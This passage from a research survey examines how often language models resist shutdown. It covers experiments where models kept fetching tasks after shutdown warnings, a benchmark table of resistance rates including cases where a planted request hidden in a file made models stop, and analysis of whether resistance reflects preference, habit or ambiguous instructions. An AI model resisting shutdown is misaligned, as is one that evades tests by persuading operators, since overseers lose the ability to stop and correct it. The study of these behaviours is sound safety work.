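Several newer methods avoid building an altered model. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) samples only from the original model and periodically shifts effort toward partly written answers that look likely to end in failure. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), which targets probabilities between $10^{-5}$ and $10^{-9}$, splits a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, three stages that each have a 1% chance, given the one before, make up a one-in-a-million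 event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) targets models that act as agents, the case that matters most for shutdown.

### Experiments on shutdown resistance

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues (2026) gave thirteen models math problems, which the models fetched one at a time by running a command. Partway through, a message warned that running the command again would shut the model down. A model counted as resisting if it still answered later problems. Thorstad reports that OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs.

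When the researchers instructed the models in the user's prompt to comply with shutdown, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate was 67% when it was also told to comply even if this interfered with the task, and 2% when it was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. According to *The Law of Stop* (2026), moving the shutdown instruction from the user's message to the system prompt made models more likely to resist, although system prompts normally take precedence.

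Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda (2025) ran a similar test in Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?*, with 1,000 runs of Gemini 2.5 Pro for each version. They counted a run as compliant only if the model's next action was to fetch the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

| Instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro | Complied at once |
|---|---|
| No advance mention of shutdown | 7% |
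| Told that a shutdown message may come and to comply | 84% |
| Told that shutdown takes priority, and how to trigger it | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

Having no failures in 1,000 runs is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, by the formula above. o3 and o4-mini also complied with the clarified instructions in all 500 of their runs each, which is consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.6%. The 93% noncompliance rate in the first row isn't comparable with Schlatter and colleagues' rates, because it includes runs in which Gemini only saved its work or submitted its answers early.

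Tests on newer models give lower rates, though in different situations. *ShutdownMod* ran 63,000 tests on seven models by inserting shutdown requests into recorded coding sessions. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that the request was genuine. The table shows the results for command-line tasks. The last two columns come from separate, smaller tests without the signature check. In the tests for the last column, the request was hidden in a file or query result that the model read while working, so stopping was the wrong response.

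| Model | Resisted | Made no clear decision | Resisted without signature check | Obeyed a planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 14.4% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 20.0% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 2.0% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 0.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 0.2% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
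| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 6.1% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

"Resisted" means that the model postponed or rejected the shutdown, or tried to go on working. The next column counts empty or malformed replies, which are also failures under the formal definition of obedience, so Fable 5's failure rate is 6.1% rather than zero. A tester who counted only explicit objections would have missed 71% of the resistance on these tasks, because most resisting models issued another command instead.

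Without the signature check, refusing can be reasonable, since a stop request from an unknown source may be an attack. But in recorded conversations with real developers, 61% of cases of resistance came after the model had confirmed the signature. Resistance also varied with the wording of the request. On the command-line tasks, Qwen resisted 27.5% of requests that cited a production emergency and 2.3% of those that said the task had been cancelled.

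*ShutdownMod* doesn't test whether a model would stop its operators from sending a request, so a model that talked them out of it would get a perfect score. Models may also behave differently if they recognize a test. AI judges found the developer conversations much harder to identify as tests than the benchmark tasks, and about as hard as real use.

### What a rate says about the agent

Suppose a model resists shutdown in 73% of runs, averaged over many wordings of the request. Different kinds of agent could produce this figure, and they would respond differently if resisting carried a penalty. The table lists values in the model's own units, and the penalty lowers the value of resisting.

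| Kind of agent | Rate within one wording | Average at cost 1 | Average at cost 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent maximizer that breaks ties with a biased coin | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| Softmax policy at temperature 1 that values resisting 1 more than stopping | 73% | 50% | 2% |
| Agent that reads 73% of wordings as an order to finish the task, whatever the cost | 0% or 100% | 73% | 73% |

Repeating each wording many times identifies the agent that is sensitive to wording. Raising the penalty for resisting in small steps then distinguishes indifference from a weak preference, because an indifferent maximizer stops resisting as soon as there is any penalty.

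The second distinction is less clear for trained language models. Training that penalizes departures from a base model carries over that model's habits. A model that got no reward for resisting, but whose base model resisted 73% of the time, could therefore match the second row no matter how much it had to give up to resist. Varying what a model must give up to keep running measures how much it will give up, but not whether a preference or a habit is responsible.

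The math-problem experiments varied the wording and the stakes, but the model never had to give anything up to resist. Telling Gemini that a newer model would replace it only raised what it stood to lose by complying. Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that ambiguous instructions explain the resistance better than a survival drive, though they say a mild preference for survival remains possible. A commenter on their post argued that the models might recognize that avoiding shutdown is useful for their task but give more weight to explicit orders. Both accounts predict that clear instructions will work and that a model with no unfinished task will comply. Their predictions differ when orders are vague and a task is long, so a test that only makes the orders clearer can't show which account is right.

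One test would keep the instructions fixed and deduct a growing share of the task score for continuing after a stop request. Cullen and colleagues gave language models similar problems, in which delaying shutdown meant doing worse work. After ordinary training, all four models accepted worse work less often when the gain from delay was small. That looks more like a graded preference than a tie, although the training had rewarded higher scores and the two sets of problems differed.

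A rate near 50% is also poor evidence that a model is randomizing on purpose. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) asked models to draw numbers from a specified distribution, such as a uniform one. The numbers didn't match the requested distribution at any of the temperatures or cut-offs tested, even at a temperature of 10. If a safety design needs a model to pick each of two options half the time, an ordinary random number generator should make the draw.
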